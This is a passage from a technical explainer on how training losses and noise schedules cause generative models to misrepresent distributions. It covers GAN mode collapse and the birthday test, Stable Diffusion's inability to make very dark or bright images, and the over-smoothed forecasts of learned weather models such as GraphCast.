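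The network was the same in both cases, so the larger error came from how the experimenters used it. They designed the schedules to do harm, so 31% is not an estimate of what happens in practice. But developers often speed up image generation by taking fewer, larger steps, and Dennehy and colleagues warn that this may distort proportions while individual outputs look accurate. Developers who find such an error can restore steps at the middle levels or fine-tune the model towards the right proportions.

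### Where the insensitivity remains

Some applications need the probability density as well as samples from it. Chemists, for example, want to know how probable one shape of a molecule is compared with another. For this purpose, a network can output an energy, which is minus the log density up to a constant, at each noise level. The score is minus the gradient of the energy, so developers can train the network by score matching. OuYang, Grenioux and Hernández-Lobato (2026) find in *A Diffusive Classification Loss for Learning Energy-based Generative Models* that the resulting energies can give the wrong proportions for separate groups of outputs.

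This is compatible with the results on generated samples. The sensitivity index compares mixtures that have the same proportion at every noise level, but the score-matching loss does not require a network to keep the proportion constant. The network's energy could imply 20/80 at the middle levels and 50/50 at the lowest one with almost no increase in loss. The samples would still come out close to 20/80, because the middle levels determine the split, but reading the proportions off the low-noise energy would give 50/50. Zhang and colleagues had described a similar effect in 2022, when they found that adding noise to the data and gradually removing it helps early in training, but the insensitivity returns once the noise is nearly gone.

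OuYang and colleagues add a second loss to tie the noise levels together. The model has to identify which level a value came from, using its densities at the different levels. The answer depends on the heights of the densities as well as their slopes, so wrong proportions now raise the loss. On a mixture of 40 bell curves in 128 dimensions, the second loss averaged 4.4 in models trained with it and 384 in models trained on score matching alone, although the score-matching models generated samples that were at least as good.

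That comparison favours the models trained on the measure. A better test used alanine dipeptide, a small molecule whose free-energy difference between solvent and vacuum has a reference value of 29.43. Adding the second loss to an existing method moved its estimate from 27.30 to 29.02. OuYang and colleagues have not yet tried the method on large image models.

### Adversarial training with a limited discriminator

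A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator turns random numbers into an image. The discriminator takes an image and outputs a number *D* between 0 and 1, which should be high for real images and low for generated ones. Training adjusts the discriminator to raise the average of ln *D* over real images plus the average of ln(1 − *D*) over generated ones, and adjusts the generator to lower the same sum. Once the discriminator can do no better than output ½ for every image, it provides no further training signal to the generator.

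With unlimited data and a discriminator of unlimited capacity, the generator could make its outputs indistinguishable from the target only by matching the target exactly. *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* (Arora, Ge and colleagues, 2017) proves that this guarantee is much weaker for discriminators of limited size. Suppose a generator can produce only *m* different images, all equally often, and that these are a random sample from the target. Any one discriminator's average output over the *m* images will be close to its average over the whole target, just as a poll of randomly chosen voters gives roughly the same result as asking the whole electorate. Because a network with *p* parameters can represent only a limited number of meaningfully different discriminators, the two averages agree to within a small margin *ε* for all of them at once if *m* is large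 enough.

The required *m* grows roughly in proportion to *p*/*ε*². Doubling the discriminator's size therefore only roughly doubles the number of images the generator needs. Showing the discriminator more real images does not help, because the limit comes from the discriminator's size. The generator does not have to copy its training data either, since the *m* images could all be new. Researchers call this lack of variety mode collapse. Arora and colleagues add that if the human visual system works like a network of moderate size, such a generator's images could look realistic to people too.

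The proof shows that a generator with few distinct outputs can have a nearly optimal loss. Experiments are needed to determine whether training produces such generators.

### The birthday test

Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, devised a way to estimate the number of distinct outputs without looking through all of them. It relies on the birthday paradox: among only 23 people, the chance that two share a birthday is better than even, because 23 people form 253 pairs. If a generator has *N* equally likely images, the chance that *s* samples contain no repeat is about exp(−*s*²/2*N*). This equals one half when *N* = *s*²/(2 ln 2), or about 0.72*s*². An even chance of a repeat among 400 samples therefore implies roughly 115,000 equally likely images. (Arora and Zhang use the simpler rule *N* ≈ *s*², which gives 160,000.)

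Generated images almost never match pixel for pixel, so the test looks for near-duplicates. A program picks the 20 most similar pairs in a batch, and a person decides whether any of them are near-duplicates. *Theoretical Limitations of Encoder-Decoder GAN architectures* (2017) notes that this visual check prevents false positives.

Arora and Zhang applied the test to GANs trained on more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities. For a standard GAN, about 400 faces were enough for an even chance of a repeat, and a variant that combined three generators did no better. A third design needed about 1,000, which implies around 720,000 equally likely faces, more than the number in the training set but far fewer than the number of distinct real faces. On a dataset of small pictures with 6,000 images in each category, the best generator available repeated itself within about 50 samples for cars and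 for frogs, which implies about 1,800 equally likely images of each. The duplicates did not closely resemble any training image, so the generator was not simply copying. With larger discriminators, the estimated number of distinct faces grew almost in proportion to discriminator size before levelling off, as the theory suggests, though Arora and Zhang call this a crude first test.

The test's main assumption is that all outputs are equally likely, as *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2018) points out. If one image has a 10% chance of appearing and the rest are endlessly varied, 20 samples will contain a repeat about 61% of the time. Something similar happened with a GAN trained on bedrooms. Spoiled images with the same noise pattern made up 43 of 900 samples and formed the most similar pairs, while the clean images contained no near-duplicates. Arora and Zhang reply that concentrating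 probability in this way is itself a fault. That is true of the spoiled bedrooms, but some targets do contain a few very common outputs, and in those cases the fair comparison is with the result of the same test on real data.

A crude measure of similarity misses some duplicates, so the test's estimates are upper bounds. The test does not work on blurry images, because people cannot tell whether two of them match. It is also insensitive to the error in the bell-curve example. A generator that made 80% of its faces young when the target had only 20% would pass easily if each group were varied enough.

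Later theory suggested ways around the problem. *On the Discrimination-Generalization Tradeoff in GANs* (2017) describes a trade-off in which the set of possible discriminators must be rich enough to tell different distributions apart, yet small enough for results on a finite sample to hold for new data. It argues that several existing methods achieved both. *Approximability of Discriminators Implies Diversity in GANs* (2018) shows that discriminators designed for a particular family of generators can, in principle, reduce mode collapse.

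The counts of distinct faces and frogs come from the small networks of 2017 and are weak evidence about current image generators. Diffusion models have since replaced GANs for most image generation, and the theorem does not apply to their basic training loss, which involves no discriminator. The theorem still applies to any loss or metric that compares real and generated data through the average output of a network of limited size.

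## Image models that could not make dark or bright pictures

For some time, Stable Diffusion, an image generator that many other projects build on, could not make very dark or very bright pictures. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Common Diffusion Noise Schedules and Sample Steps are Flawed*, report that in versions up to 2.1 the average brightness of an image always came out near 0, on a scale from −1 to 1, even when the prompt called for a much darker or brighter one. Requests for a plain black image or a white background failed, although the training data included such pictures. Most individual outputs looked normal, and the error showed in their average brightness. Several groups then changed the training or generation procedure and compared the results, so the case can serve as an experiment on the mismatch between training and use.

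### The noising formula and the simplified loss

To make a training example for a diffusion model, software mixes a picture with random noise:

noisy picture = *a* × picture + *b* × noise, where *a*² + *b*² = 1.

The noise for each number in the picture is drawn independently from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The noise schedule sets *a* for each of about 1,000 steps, and *a* falls from almost 1 at the first step to almost 0 at the last. The signal-to-noise ratio of a step is *a*²/*b*².

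In *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020) started from a bound on the log-likelihood that includes, for each step, the squared error of the network's noise estimate multiplied by a weight. With their schedule, the three least noisy steps have roughly 20 to 50 times the weight of the noisiest. Ho and colleagues dropped the weights and trained on the squared error averaged evenly over all steps. On a standard set of small pictures, this improved the FID (a distance between real and generated images, where lower is better) from 13.51 to 3.17, but slightly worsened the bound on the log-loss, from 3.70 to 3.75 bits per number. More than half of those bits described details too fine to see, which helps explain how the pictures could improve while the likelihood declined.

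Dropping the loss weights did not cause the brightness defect. A network that can fit every noise level has the same best estimate at each level whatever the weights. The simplified loss also puts relatively more emphasis on the noisiest steps, which largely determine overall brightness.

### A trace of the picture at the last step

The defect comes from the end of the schedule. Lin and colleagues calculated that at Stable Diffusion's last step *a* is 0.068265 and *b* is 0.997667, so even the noisiest training input contains the picture at about 7% strength. The noise hides this trace at any single position, but averaging over the whole picture cancels most of the noise and leaves the trace. The network learns to estimate the picture's average from the average of its input. But generation starts from pure noise, whose average is close to zero. The network processes this like the trace of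 a picture of medium brightness, so the output also has medium brightness.

Stable Diffusion works on a compressed version of the picture, a 64 by 64 grid with one number per position in each of four channels. The average of 4,096 independent noise values in one channel has a standard deviation of 1/√4,096, or about 0.016. After the picture is scaled by 0.068, an average of 0.5 in that channel becomes 0.034, more than twice that standard deviation. If half of all training pictures had an average of 0.5 and the other half −0.5, the sign of the noisy input's average would be enough to tell which half a picture came from about 98.6% of the time.

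The trace is easier to detect on a larger grid, because more noise values cancel. The table compares the trace of a picture with an average of 0.5 to the standard deviation of the noise average, for three schedules that Lin and colleagues examined:

| Schedule | *a* at the last step | Trace | Trace ÷ noise, 64 × 64 grid | Trace ÷ noise, 256 × 256 grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | 0.068 | 0.034 | 2.2 | 8.8 |
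| Linear (Ho and colleagues) | 0.0064 | 0.0032 | 0.20 | 0.81 |
| Cosine | 0.000049 | 0.000025 | 0.0016 | 0.006 |

Lin and colleagues argue that every schedule that leaves some signal at the end has the same flaw, though it is harder to notice in the others. The cosine schedule leaves too little signal to matter at either size.

Even a perfectly trained network would make this error. Suppose the training pictures' averages in one channel follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5. At the last step, the network could estimate a picture's average from its input to within about 0.23 (0.016 divided by 0.068). A perfect network would draw from the pictures that could have produced its input, each with the correct probability. If it started from pure noise, the averages of its pictures would have a standard deviation of about 0.28 instead of 0.5. About 1 in 5,000 of its pictures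 would have an average above 1, compared with 1 in 44 of the training pictures.

Experiments by Zhang, Chang and colleagues in *Preserving Image Properties Through Initializations in Diffusion Models* support this diagnosis. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on retail photographs of clothing with plain backgrounds. When generation started from pure noise, the model produced erratic backgrounds, even with prompts from the training data. When they mixed a training photograph into the starting noise, in the same proportion as at the last training step, the same model produced plain backgrounds from the same prompts. Only the starting input had changed, so the pure noise had caused the erratic backgrounds. Mixing in a rough approximation of a typical photograph also worked, without retraining.

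Zhang, Chang and colleagues also derived a rule of thumb for when a network cannot distinguish the last training input from pure noise: *a*² must be no larger than about 1 divided by the number of values in the compressed picture. Stable Diffusion's compressed picture has 16,384 values, so the limit is about 0.00006. Its *a*² is 0.0047, about 76 times that limit.

### Why the training loss gave no warning

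The mismatch could not show up in the loss because training never gave the network pure noise. The likelihood bound contains a term for the gap between the last noisy input and pure noise, but with a fixed schedule the network's parameters don't affect this term, so Ho and colleagues left it out. In their experiments it was only about 0.00001 bits per number. With Stable Diffusion's schedule, and numbers whose average square is 1, it would be about 0.003 bits per number, which is still small but adds up to about 55 bits over the 16,384 numbers of one compressed picture.

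Errors in the average would have little effect on the loss even if training did include pure noise. The noise in each channel can vary in 4,096 independent directions, and the average is only one of them. *A Probabilistic Formulation of Offset Noise in Diffusion Models* (Kutsuna, 2024) shows that average brightness follows the same noising formula as a single number, except that the variance of the noise is 1/*n* for a picture of *n* numbers. A network that always predicts zero has a loss of 1, while one that predicts the noise perfectly, except that it always sets the average to zero, has a loss of 1/4,096, or 0.00024. At Stable Diffusion's last step, that loss corresponds to misjudging the picture's average by about 0.23.

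Average brightness is only one of the 4,096 directions that the loss covers, but a brightness histogram measures it directly. Anyone who generated a few dozen dark pictures and averaged the pixels in each would have seen the defect.

### Ending the schedule in pure noise

Lin and colleagues made four changes together. One was to rescale the schedule so that *a* is exactly zero at the last step and the input contains none of the picture, a condition known as zero terminal signal-to-noise ratio.

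At that step the input is pure noise, so a network trained to predict noise could get a perfect score by copying its input. The retrained model therefore predicts the velocity, *a* × noise − *b* × picture, which at that step is the picture with its sign reversed. The input contains no information about the picture, so, as in the temperature example, the best prediction is the average of all pictures that fit the prompt. Later generation steps supply the variation. The retrained model's first prediction was indeed almost the same whatever the starting noise.

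Lin and colleagues also changed which steps the sampler uses. Samplers usually take only a few of the 1,000 steps, and common software set to take ten would choose steps 901, 801 and so on down to 1. The software started from pure noise but labelled it as an input from step 901, where *a* is about 0.12, almost twice its value at step 1,000. Lin and colleagues instead used steps 1,000, 900 and so on down to 100.

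The remaining change was to guidance, a technique that exaggerates the difference between the network's outputs with and without the user's prompt. Guidance overexposed pictures once the terminal signal approached zero, so Lin and colleagues scaled the standard deviation of the guided output back towards its value without guidance.

They fine-tuned one copy of Stable Diffusion 2.1 with all four changes and another on the same data without them. The corrected model produced black or white backgrounds when prompted, while the other's images still had medium brightness. The corrected model's FID was 21.66, against 22.96 for the other (lower is better). The difference is small given that only the corrected model could make very dark or bright pictures, probably because the test used captions of ordinary photographs, which rarely call for extreme brightness.

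The experiment does not show how much each change contributed. Lin and colleagues also illustrated the effect on brightness with examples rather than a histogram. Velocity prediction alone is probably not enough to correct the brightness, because in Kutsuna's experiments on artificial data, a standard diffusion model trained to predict velocity still produced the wrong brightness distribution.

In practice, the terminal signal does not have to be exactly zero. *Improvements to SDXL in NovelAI Diffusion V3* (2024) describes a commercial image model, based on Stable Diffusion's successor SDXL, whose schedule ends with noise 20,000 times as strong as the signal. Its developers found that a noise-to-signal ratio somewhere between 136 and 317 was enough to stop the model from relying on a leaked average in pictures of 832 by 1,216 pixels. Stable Diffusion's original ratio is about 15. At a ratio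 of 136, an average of 0.5 on the compressed grid for that picture size would leave a trace less than half the standard deviation of the noise's average, which agrees with Lin and colleagues' explanation.

### Offset noise

Nicholas Guttenberg had proposed a simpler remedy, described in Weights & Biases' *Multi-Resolution Noise for Diffusion Model Training*. During training, the software draws one extra random number per channel, multiplies it by 0.1, and adds it to the noise at every position. This offset noise raises the standard deviation of the noise average from 0.016 to about 0.10. The trace of 0.034 is then only a third of the typical noise average, so the input carries little information about the picture's brightness. As Lin and colleagues explain, the network learns to ignore the average of its input and can change the brightness at any step.

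A short period of fine-tuning was enough to make darker and brighter pictures possible, and SDXL's developers adopted the technique. Lin and colleagues object that it does not remove the leak and may produce pictures that are too dark or too bright compared with the true distribution. Training and use also still differ, because generation normally starts from ordinary noise, whose average has a standard deviation of 0.016, while the network was trained on noise whose average varies about six times as much.

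Kutsuna's experiments partly support the objection. They used artificial pictures, each made up of 2 to 200 numbers, with average brightness spread evenly between −2 and 2, so a correct model should produce a flat histogram of average brightness. With 10 numbers or fewer, the standard model and one trained with offset noise both came close. At 200 numbers, the standard model produced too few of the darkest pictures, and the offset-noise model's histogram was not flat either.

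Kutsuna's own method makes the shared part of the noise grow with the noise level and also includes it in the starting noise. Its histogram stayed close to flat at every size. But in the version that predicts velocity, about 10 of 5,000 samples of 200 numbers each fell far outside the range of the data. The tests used small networks, and Kutsuna leaves real images to future work. The tests also do not isolate the effect of the leak, because the strongest noise in the schedule was only ten times the scale of the data.

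### An added step before generation

Retraining a popular model can break the tools people have built on it. In *One More Step*, Hu, Zheng and colleagues therefore left the model unchanged and corrected its starting input. They trained a small extra network to estimate, from pure noise, the average picture for a prompt. The software mixes this estimate with noise at the strength of the last training step, which gives the original model the kind of input it had in training. Models that use the same compressed format can share one extra network, and a version with only 3.7 million parameters still worked.

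Five example pictures from SDXL had average brightness between 0.27 and 0.56, on a scale from 0 to 1. With the added step, the range for the same prompts was 0.06 to 0.77. Hu and colleagues also gave the added step a different prompt from the main model's. Putting words such as "dark" or "bright" in that prompt alone changed the finished picture's brightness, which confirms that the starting input strongly affects it.

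For a broader test, they generated pictures from 10,000 photo captions and used the Wasserstein distance to compare distributions of average brightness. For a single quantity such as brightness, this distance is the average amount values must shift to turn one distribution into the other. The table also gives recall, the share of real pictures that resemble something the model generates.

| Model | Brightness distance, before → after | FID, before → after | Recall, before → after |
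|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 22.47 → 7.84 | 12.52 → 14.74 | 0.55 → 0.46 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 21.63 → 7.70 | 14.10 → 15.72 | 0.55 → 0.48 |
| SDXL | 11.08 → 7.25 | 13.14 → 13.29 | 0.52 → 0.49 |

The added step cut the brightness distance by about two thirds in the older models and by a third in SDXL. SDXL started at about half the distance of the older models. Offset noise may already have helped, but SDXL also differs from them in many other ways.

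FID became worse for all three models. Hu and colleagues discount this because earlier research found that FID on these captions tends not to match how attractive people find the pictures. The fall in recall is harder to dismiss because it suggests that the corrected outputs cover less of the variety in real photographs. Anyone judging by FID alone would have rejected the correction, even though it brought the brightness distribution much closer to the target. Measuring only brightness would have missed the possible loss of variety.

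### Newer image models

All the Stable Diffusion models in these experiments date from 2023 or earlier. Many newer image models train with schedules that end in pure noise, so their last training input contains no trace of the picture. This removes the cause that Lin and colleagues identified, but the image models of 2025 and 2026 may still not reproduce the brightness of their training data. Kutsuna points to a difficulty that remains when the trace is very small. Just before the last step, the noisy versions of a dark and a bright picture have almost the same average, so a small error by the network can become a large error in brightness. Comparing the brightness of current models' outputs with that of real pictures for the same captions would help show whether they make such errors.

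## Weather forecasts that are too smooth

Learned weather models have an error comparable to Stable Diffusion's brightness error, but it comes from the loss itself rather than from a mismatch between training and use. Models trained on squared error match or beat the best physics-based forecasts on that measure, yet their maps contain too little small-scale detail, so storms are too weak and fronts too gradual. Meteorologists can measure how much detail is missing at each length scale, and several groups have changed the loss to see whether that restores it.

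Much of this work uses GraphCast, a neural network from Google DeepMind. It takes the two most recent states of the atmosphere and predicts the state six hours ahead, about 86 million numbers for temperature, wind, humidity and other quantities. To forecast several days ahead, it uses its own output as the next input. GraphCast is deterministic, meaning the same starting state always gives the same forecast. It was trained on reconstructions of past weather that combine observations with a physics-based model. The best known of these is ERA5, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts.

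### The power spectrum and effective resolution

A global map of temperature or wind can be written as a sum of waves of different lengths. The wavenumber is the number of full waves that fit around the Earth, so wavenumber 32 means a wavelength of about 1,250 km (40,000 km divided by 32). The power spectrum shows the energy at each wavenumber. This energy is the sum of the squared amplitudes of the waves with that wavenumber, so halving their amplitudes leaves a quarter of the energy.

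At large scales, the wind's energy falls roughly with the cube of the wavenumber, so waves a tenth as long have about a thousandth of the energy. The squared error of a whole map is the sum of the squared errors at all scales, so a forecast can lose most of its fine detail with little effect on the total, although a plot of its spectrum would clearly show the loss.

Effective resolution is the shortest wavelength at which a model still produces realistic variation. It is usually much coarser than the model's grid spacing, which is about 28 km for GraphCast. Estimates of effective resolution depend on how much lost energy counts as unrealistic, and researchers use different thresholds.

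### Why squared error shrinks uncertain detail

Subich, Husain and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting*, derive the smoothing from the loss. Consider a single length scale, in units that give the true weather a variance of 1. If the forecast has amplitude *σ* (its standard deviation) and correlation *ρ* with the truth, its expected squared error is

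*σ*² + 1 − 2*σρ* = (*σ* − *ρ*)² + 1 − *ρ*².

For a given correlation *ρ*, the error is smallest when the amplitude *σ* equals *ρ*. If the correlation is 0.6, the best amplitude is 0.6, which leaves 36% of the true energy and gives an error of 0.64. Raising the amplitude of the same pattern to a realistic 1 increases the error by a quarter, to 0.80. In general, a realistic amplitude multiplies the smallest possible error by 2/(1 + *ρ*). This factor is close to 1 for weather the model predicts well and approaches 2 for weather it can't predict at all.

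Short waves are usually harder to predict than long ones, and waves of every length become harder to predict further ahead. A model that minimises squared error therefore loses fine detail first, and its maps become smoother with each forecast day.

Meteorologists already knew this effect as the double penalty. Suppose a storm of strength 1 will hit one of two towns, with equal probability. A forecast that puts the storm in one town is perfect half the time. The other half, it has a squared error of 1 for the town the storm hits and another 1 for the town where it wrongly predicted one, so its expected error is 1. A forecast of no storm has the same expected error. A forecast of a half-strength storm in both towns has an error of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, even though that outcome is impossible.

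Uncertainty about direction has a similar effect on wind speed. Two equally likely winds of 10 metres per second at right angles to each other average to a wind of about 7. In *FastNet*, Dunstan, Strickson and colleagues (2025) changed the loss for a weather model from the UK's Met Office and the Alan Turing Institute so that it scored speed and direction separately. This brought the distribution of forecast wind speeds closer to the real one, though the strongest winds were still too rare.

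Trained models come close to the theoretical optimum. Subich and colleagues followed a coarser version of GraphCast during training and compared the amplitude and correlation of temperature waves about 400 km long. The amplitude fell quickly, then partly recovered as the network learned to predict those waves, staying close to the correlation throughout. *Learning to Advect* (2026) reports that GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and PARADIS all approach the optimum. In *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026), Garg, Gergel and colleagues ran ten models with very different architectures from 30 starting dates. All the models trained on squared error lost energy at small scales, which suggests that the loss is the cause, not the design of any one network.

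### The modified spherical harmonic loss

Subich and colleagues then changed the loss. If *A* is the forecast's amplitude at one scale and *B* the true amplitude, the ordinary squared error is

(*A* − *B*)² + 2*AB*(1 − *ρ*).

The first term penalises the wrong amplitude and the second penalises poor correlation. But the second term also shrinks when *A* does, so a model can reduce it by weakening the forecast without predicting anything better. The modified loss replaces *AB* with the larger of *A*² and *B*²:

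(*A* − *B*)² + 2 max(*A*², *B*²)(1 − *ρ*).

Lowering *A* below *B* now leaves the second term unchanged and increases the first. For *B* = 1 and a correlation of 0.6, the two losses favour different amplitudes:

| Forecast amplitude | Ordinary squared error | Modified loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.64 | 0.96 |
| 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1.2 | 1.00 | 1.19 |

The full loss sums these values over all wavenumbers. Its name comes from spherical harmonics, the mathematical term for waves on a sphere. It has no settings to adjust and, like squared error, is zero only for a perfect forecast.

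To test it, Subich and colleagues fine-tuned the published GraphCast model on data from 2016 to 2021. They began with single six-hour steps and gradually extended the forecasts to twelve steps, or three days. Fine-tuning took about 26 days of computing on one graphics processor, compared with about a year for training similar models from scratch. They then tested the fine-tuned model on weather from 2022.

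In five-day forecasts, the original GraphCast lost a quarter of the energy at a wavelength of 1,250 km and more at shorter ones. The fine-tuned model smoothed the middle scales slightly but kept its fine detail, and in long forecasts it had too much energy at wavelengths below about 160 km. Subich and colleagues describe this as an improvement in effective resolution from 1,250 km to 160 km, but the first figure marks where energy goes missing and the second where excess energy begins. Garg and colleagues repeat the two figures as a direct comparison. The spectra show a large improvement, but not an eightfold one on a common scale.

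The excess energy is a new error. A version fine-tuned only on single steps had more of it, starting at about 450 km, and its long forecasts correlated less well with the real weather. Training on longer forecasts reduced the excess but did not remove it. That training stopped at three days, so the loss never directly penalised noise that builds up later.

Two other versions had the same extra training, one with ordinary squared error and the other with absolute error. Both stayed too smooth, so it was the new loss rather than the extra training that restored the detail.

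The restored detail improved forecasts of strong winds. For tropical cyclones between June and September 2022, the original and fine-tuned models had similar position errors, but the original's storms were too weak, increasingly so in longer forecasts. The fine-tuned model's storms were about as strong as those in the data used to start the forecasts, which are slightly weaker than observed. Forecasts of surface winds at North American weather stations also became more realistic. The distribution of forecast temperatures near the ground hardly changed, because these temperatures depend strongly on elevation, which the model receives as a fixed input. Short-range rainfall forecasts became worse, probably because rain is local and never negative, so a sum of waves describes it poorly.

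### The cost in squared error

Subich and colleagues report the effect on squared error only for averages of nine forecasts started 12 hours apart, where the error changed little. Averaging removes much of the fine detail, so this result is weak evidence of how much the squared error increases for a single forecast.

Dunstan and colleagues tested single forecasts from FastNet, a model with a grid spacing of about 100 km, after fine-tuning it with a version of the same loss. The root-mean-square error (the square root of the average squared error) rose by only a few percent, while the energy at small and medium scales came much closer to the real values.

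Realistic amplitude increases the total error only slightly because the long waves that dominate that error are also the most predictable. At a correlation of 0.95, realistic amplitude raises the squared error by 2.6% and its square root by 1.3%. At a correlation of 0.6, the square root rises by 12%, but the scales where correlation is that low have little energy in the first few days.

### Errors that a correct spectrum can hide

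A forecast can have a correct spectrum and still be inaccurate. A weather map for the same date in another year has a realistic spectrum, but its departures from the seasonal average have almost no correlation with this year's. Its expected squared error is therefore about twice that of forecasting the average. The spectrum measures how strong the waves are but not where their peaks lie, so a sharp front and a patch of random noise can have the same spectrum.

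Errors can also bring a forecast's energy close to the real value. Zhdanov, Lucic and colleagues (2026) compared the energy of surface winds in 24-hour forecasts with that in ERA5 in *(Sparse) Attention to the Details*. At the shortest wavelength, two deterministic models had 24% and 47% of the ERA5 energy, while their own model, Mosaic, had 97%. They also tested two deliberately flawed variants of Mosaic. One processed the weather on a coarser internal grid, which turned details too fine for that grid into spurious patterns. The other predicted the change from the current state and added it to that state, so errors in the fine detail carried over from step to step. These variants had 102% and 100% of the ERA5 energy. Anyone judging by this measure alone would have preferred the second variant to Mosaic, although some of its energy came from errors.

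FastNet has a similar flaw. Both its ordinary and its fine-tuned versions produce excess energy near wavenumber 100, which matches the spacing of the network's internal mesh. The excess appears as a honeycomb pattern in winds calculated from the pressure field. It grows during the forecast and partly offsets the smoothing, so for some quantities a measure of the total error in the spectrum improved in longer forecasts. When Dunstan and colleagues left out the waves above wavenumber 50, the same measure steadily worsened for the ordinary version. *FlowCast-ODE* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a false peak near wavenumber 90 in a model that otherwise kept more fine detail than Pangu-Weather, and tentatively attributes the peak to the size of the patches into which the network divides the map.

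Kasteleyn, Maier and colleagues (2026) developed nine measures of physical consistency to find such errors in *PhysMetrics.Weather*. Three track the total air, water and energy in the atmosphere, three compare spectra, and three check relationships between quantities such as wind and pressure. They applied these measures to ten-day forecasts started on every day of 2020. They compared three neural networks and NeuralGCM, which combines a network with physical equations, with HRES, the European Centre's high-resolution physics-based model.

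Away from the equator, large-scale winds mostly follow the pressure pattern, with small departures that also occur in the real atmosphere. The last column of the table shows how much larger or smaller these departures were in the forecasts than in ERA5. Kasteleyn and colleagues measured effective resolution as the wavelength at which a model had lost half its wind energy.

| Model | Effective resolution at 12 hours (km) | At 5 days (km) | At 10 days (km) | Wind–pressure imbalance at 10 days, relative to ERA5 (m/s) |
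|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 112 | 112 | 112 | +0.2 |
| NeuralGCM | 315 | 315 | 315 | −0.5 |
| Pangu-Weather | 269 | 486 | 505 | +1.8 |
| GraphCast | 320 | 870 | 1,127 | +2.1 |
| FuXi | 334 | 726 | 3,128 | +28.8 |

HRES and NeuralGCM kept resolving detail down to the shortest wavelength that their data could represent. GraphCast and Pangu-Weather became smoother over time, as the theory predicts. FuXi lost energy at wavelengths of about 3,000 km but had too much at the finest scales, and its winds became inconsistent with its pressure field. GraphCast and Pangu-Weather also had errors in total water, which can't be detected from a wind spectrum. Over ten days, total water relative to ERA5 rose by about 0.18% per day in GraphCast and fell by about 0.27% per day in Pangu-Weather.

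The choice of reference data matters too. HRES has more fine-scale energy than ERA5, so it scores badly on one of the spectral measures even though it isn't too smooth. It also appeared less realistic than Pangu-Weather and NeuralGCM in how temperature changes with height, but more realistic than both when Kasteleyn and colleagues used the European Centre's operational data as the reference instead.

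Subich and colleagues regard a correct spectrum as necessary for a physically plausible forecast, but not sufficient. They have not shown that the fine-tuned model behaves better in conditions unlike its training data, such as a future climate.

### Training on a distribution of outcomes

A model that produces many different forecasts from the same starting state can achieve both realistic detail and a small average error. Meteorologists call the set an ensemble and each forecast a member.

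Some ensemble models, such as Google DeepMind's GenCast, use diffusion. Others, including Mosaic, train on the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), where lower is better. For one quantity at one place, the CRPS is the average distance between the members and the actual outcome, minus half the average distance between pairs of members. The subtracted term rewards variety. In the two-temperature example, a constant forecast of 15 and faithful sampling have equal absolute errors, but the constant forecast has a CRPS of 5 and faithful sampling has a CRPS of 2.5.

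For a length scale at which the best single forecast has a correlation of 0.6, an ensemble drawn from the target distribution would give these results:

| Forecast | Share of true energy | Correlation with truth | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single forecast | 36% | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Same pattern at realistic amplitude | 100% | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| One ensemble member | 100% | 0.36 | 1.28 |
| Average of 50 members | 37% | 0.59 | 0.65 |

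A single ensemble member, like any faithful sample, has twice the smallest possible squared error. Averaging the members cancels most of their random detail and gives almost the same map as a model trained on squared error. Users can therefore have both the smooth forecast and a set of realistic ones.

The tests by Zhdanov and colleagues broadly agree with this calculation. Individual forecasts from Mosaic and another ensemble model, ArchesWeatherGen, kept 97% and 96% of the energy at the shortest wavelength. The average of Mosaic's forecasts had a root-mean-square error of 624 on a standard measure of large-scale pressure patterns ten days ahead, and ArchesWeatherGen's average had an error of 610. ArchesWeather-Mx4, a related deterministic model, had an error of 694, and HRES, which issues a single realistic forecast, had an error of 803. The squared error of HRES was 1.75 times that of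 the average of 50 NeuralGCM forecasts, which is fairly close to the theoretical factor of two, although HRES and NeuralGCM are different models.

CRPS also misses some errors because it is usually computed for each place separately. A forecast can score well if it has the right range of outcomes at each place but the wrong combinations across the map. Mosaic reduces this risk by adding random numbers inside the network, so that each draw changes the entire map in a coordinated way. Its ensembles are still slightly overconfident, with a spread of 83% to 95% of what their errors would justify.

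CRPS can also fail to distinguish smooth models from sharp ones. Subich and colleagues calculated it for sets of nine GraphCast forecasts started at different times. For five-day forecasts of the same pressure measure, CRPS was 84.3 for the original model and 80.5 after fine-tuning with the modified loss. The version fine-tuned on absolute error scored 80.6, almost as good, but its maps were still too smooth.

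### When a smooth forecast is the right one

The smooth forecast is the single map with the smallest expected squared error. The modified loss restores detail without adding information about the weather. In the example with a correlation of 0.6, the sharper map is no better correlated with the truth than the smooth one and has a larger error. A weak storm on a smooth map may reflect uncertainty about where a strong one will be.

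Smoothing does not explain all of the learned models' success. *GraphCast* (2022), the paper that introduced the model, compared it with HRES after removing short waves from both the forecasts and the reference data. GraphCast usually had the lower error however much detail remained, with exceptions such as temperature near the ground. *ThousandWorlds* (2026), a benchmark for models that predict the climates of planets outside the solar system, ranked methods by ordinary squared error and by the modified version. The two rankings were nearly the same, so smoothing had not given any method much of an advantage.

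A forecast that minimises squared error does not meet many users' needs. The power in the wind rises with the cube of its speed, so if speeds of 5 and 15 metres per second are equally likely, the power calculated from the average speed of 10 is 43% below the true average power. Someone deciding whether to evacuate a coast needs the probability of a severe storm, which a map of averages does not show. Smoothness is a defect when the target is a possible state of the atmosphere or the full range of possible states.

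According to slides by Separovic, a co-author of the work on the modified loss, Canada's weather service trained two versions of a model based on GraphCast's code, one with squared error and the other with the modified loss. It planned to put the squared-error version into operation in May 2026 as a guide for its physics-based model, and to explore the sharper version for shorter forecasts. Environment and Climate Change Canada (2026) announced the launch of the combined system that month. The learned model guides the large-scale patterns in the forecast, and the physics-based model produces the smaller patterns that matter for heavy rain and severe storms, so the learned model's smoothness does little harm.

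## Learned rewards: controlled experiments and the case of the goblins

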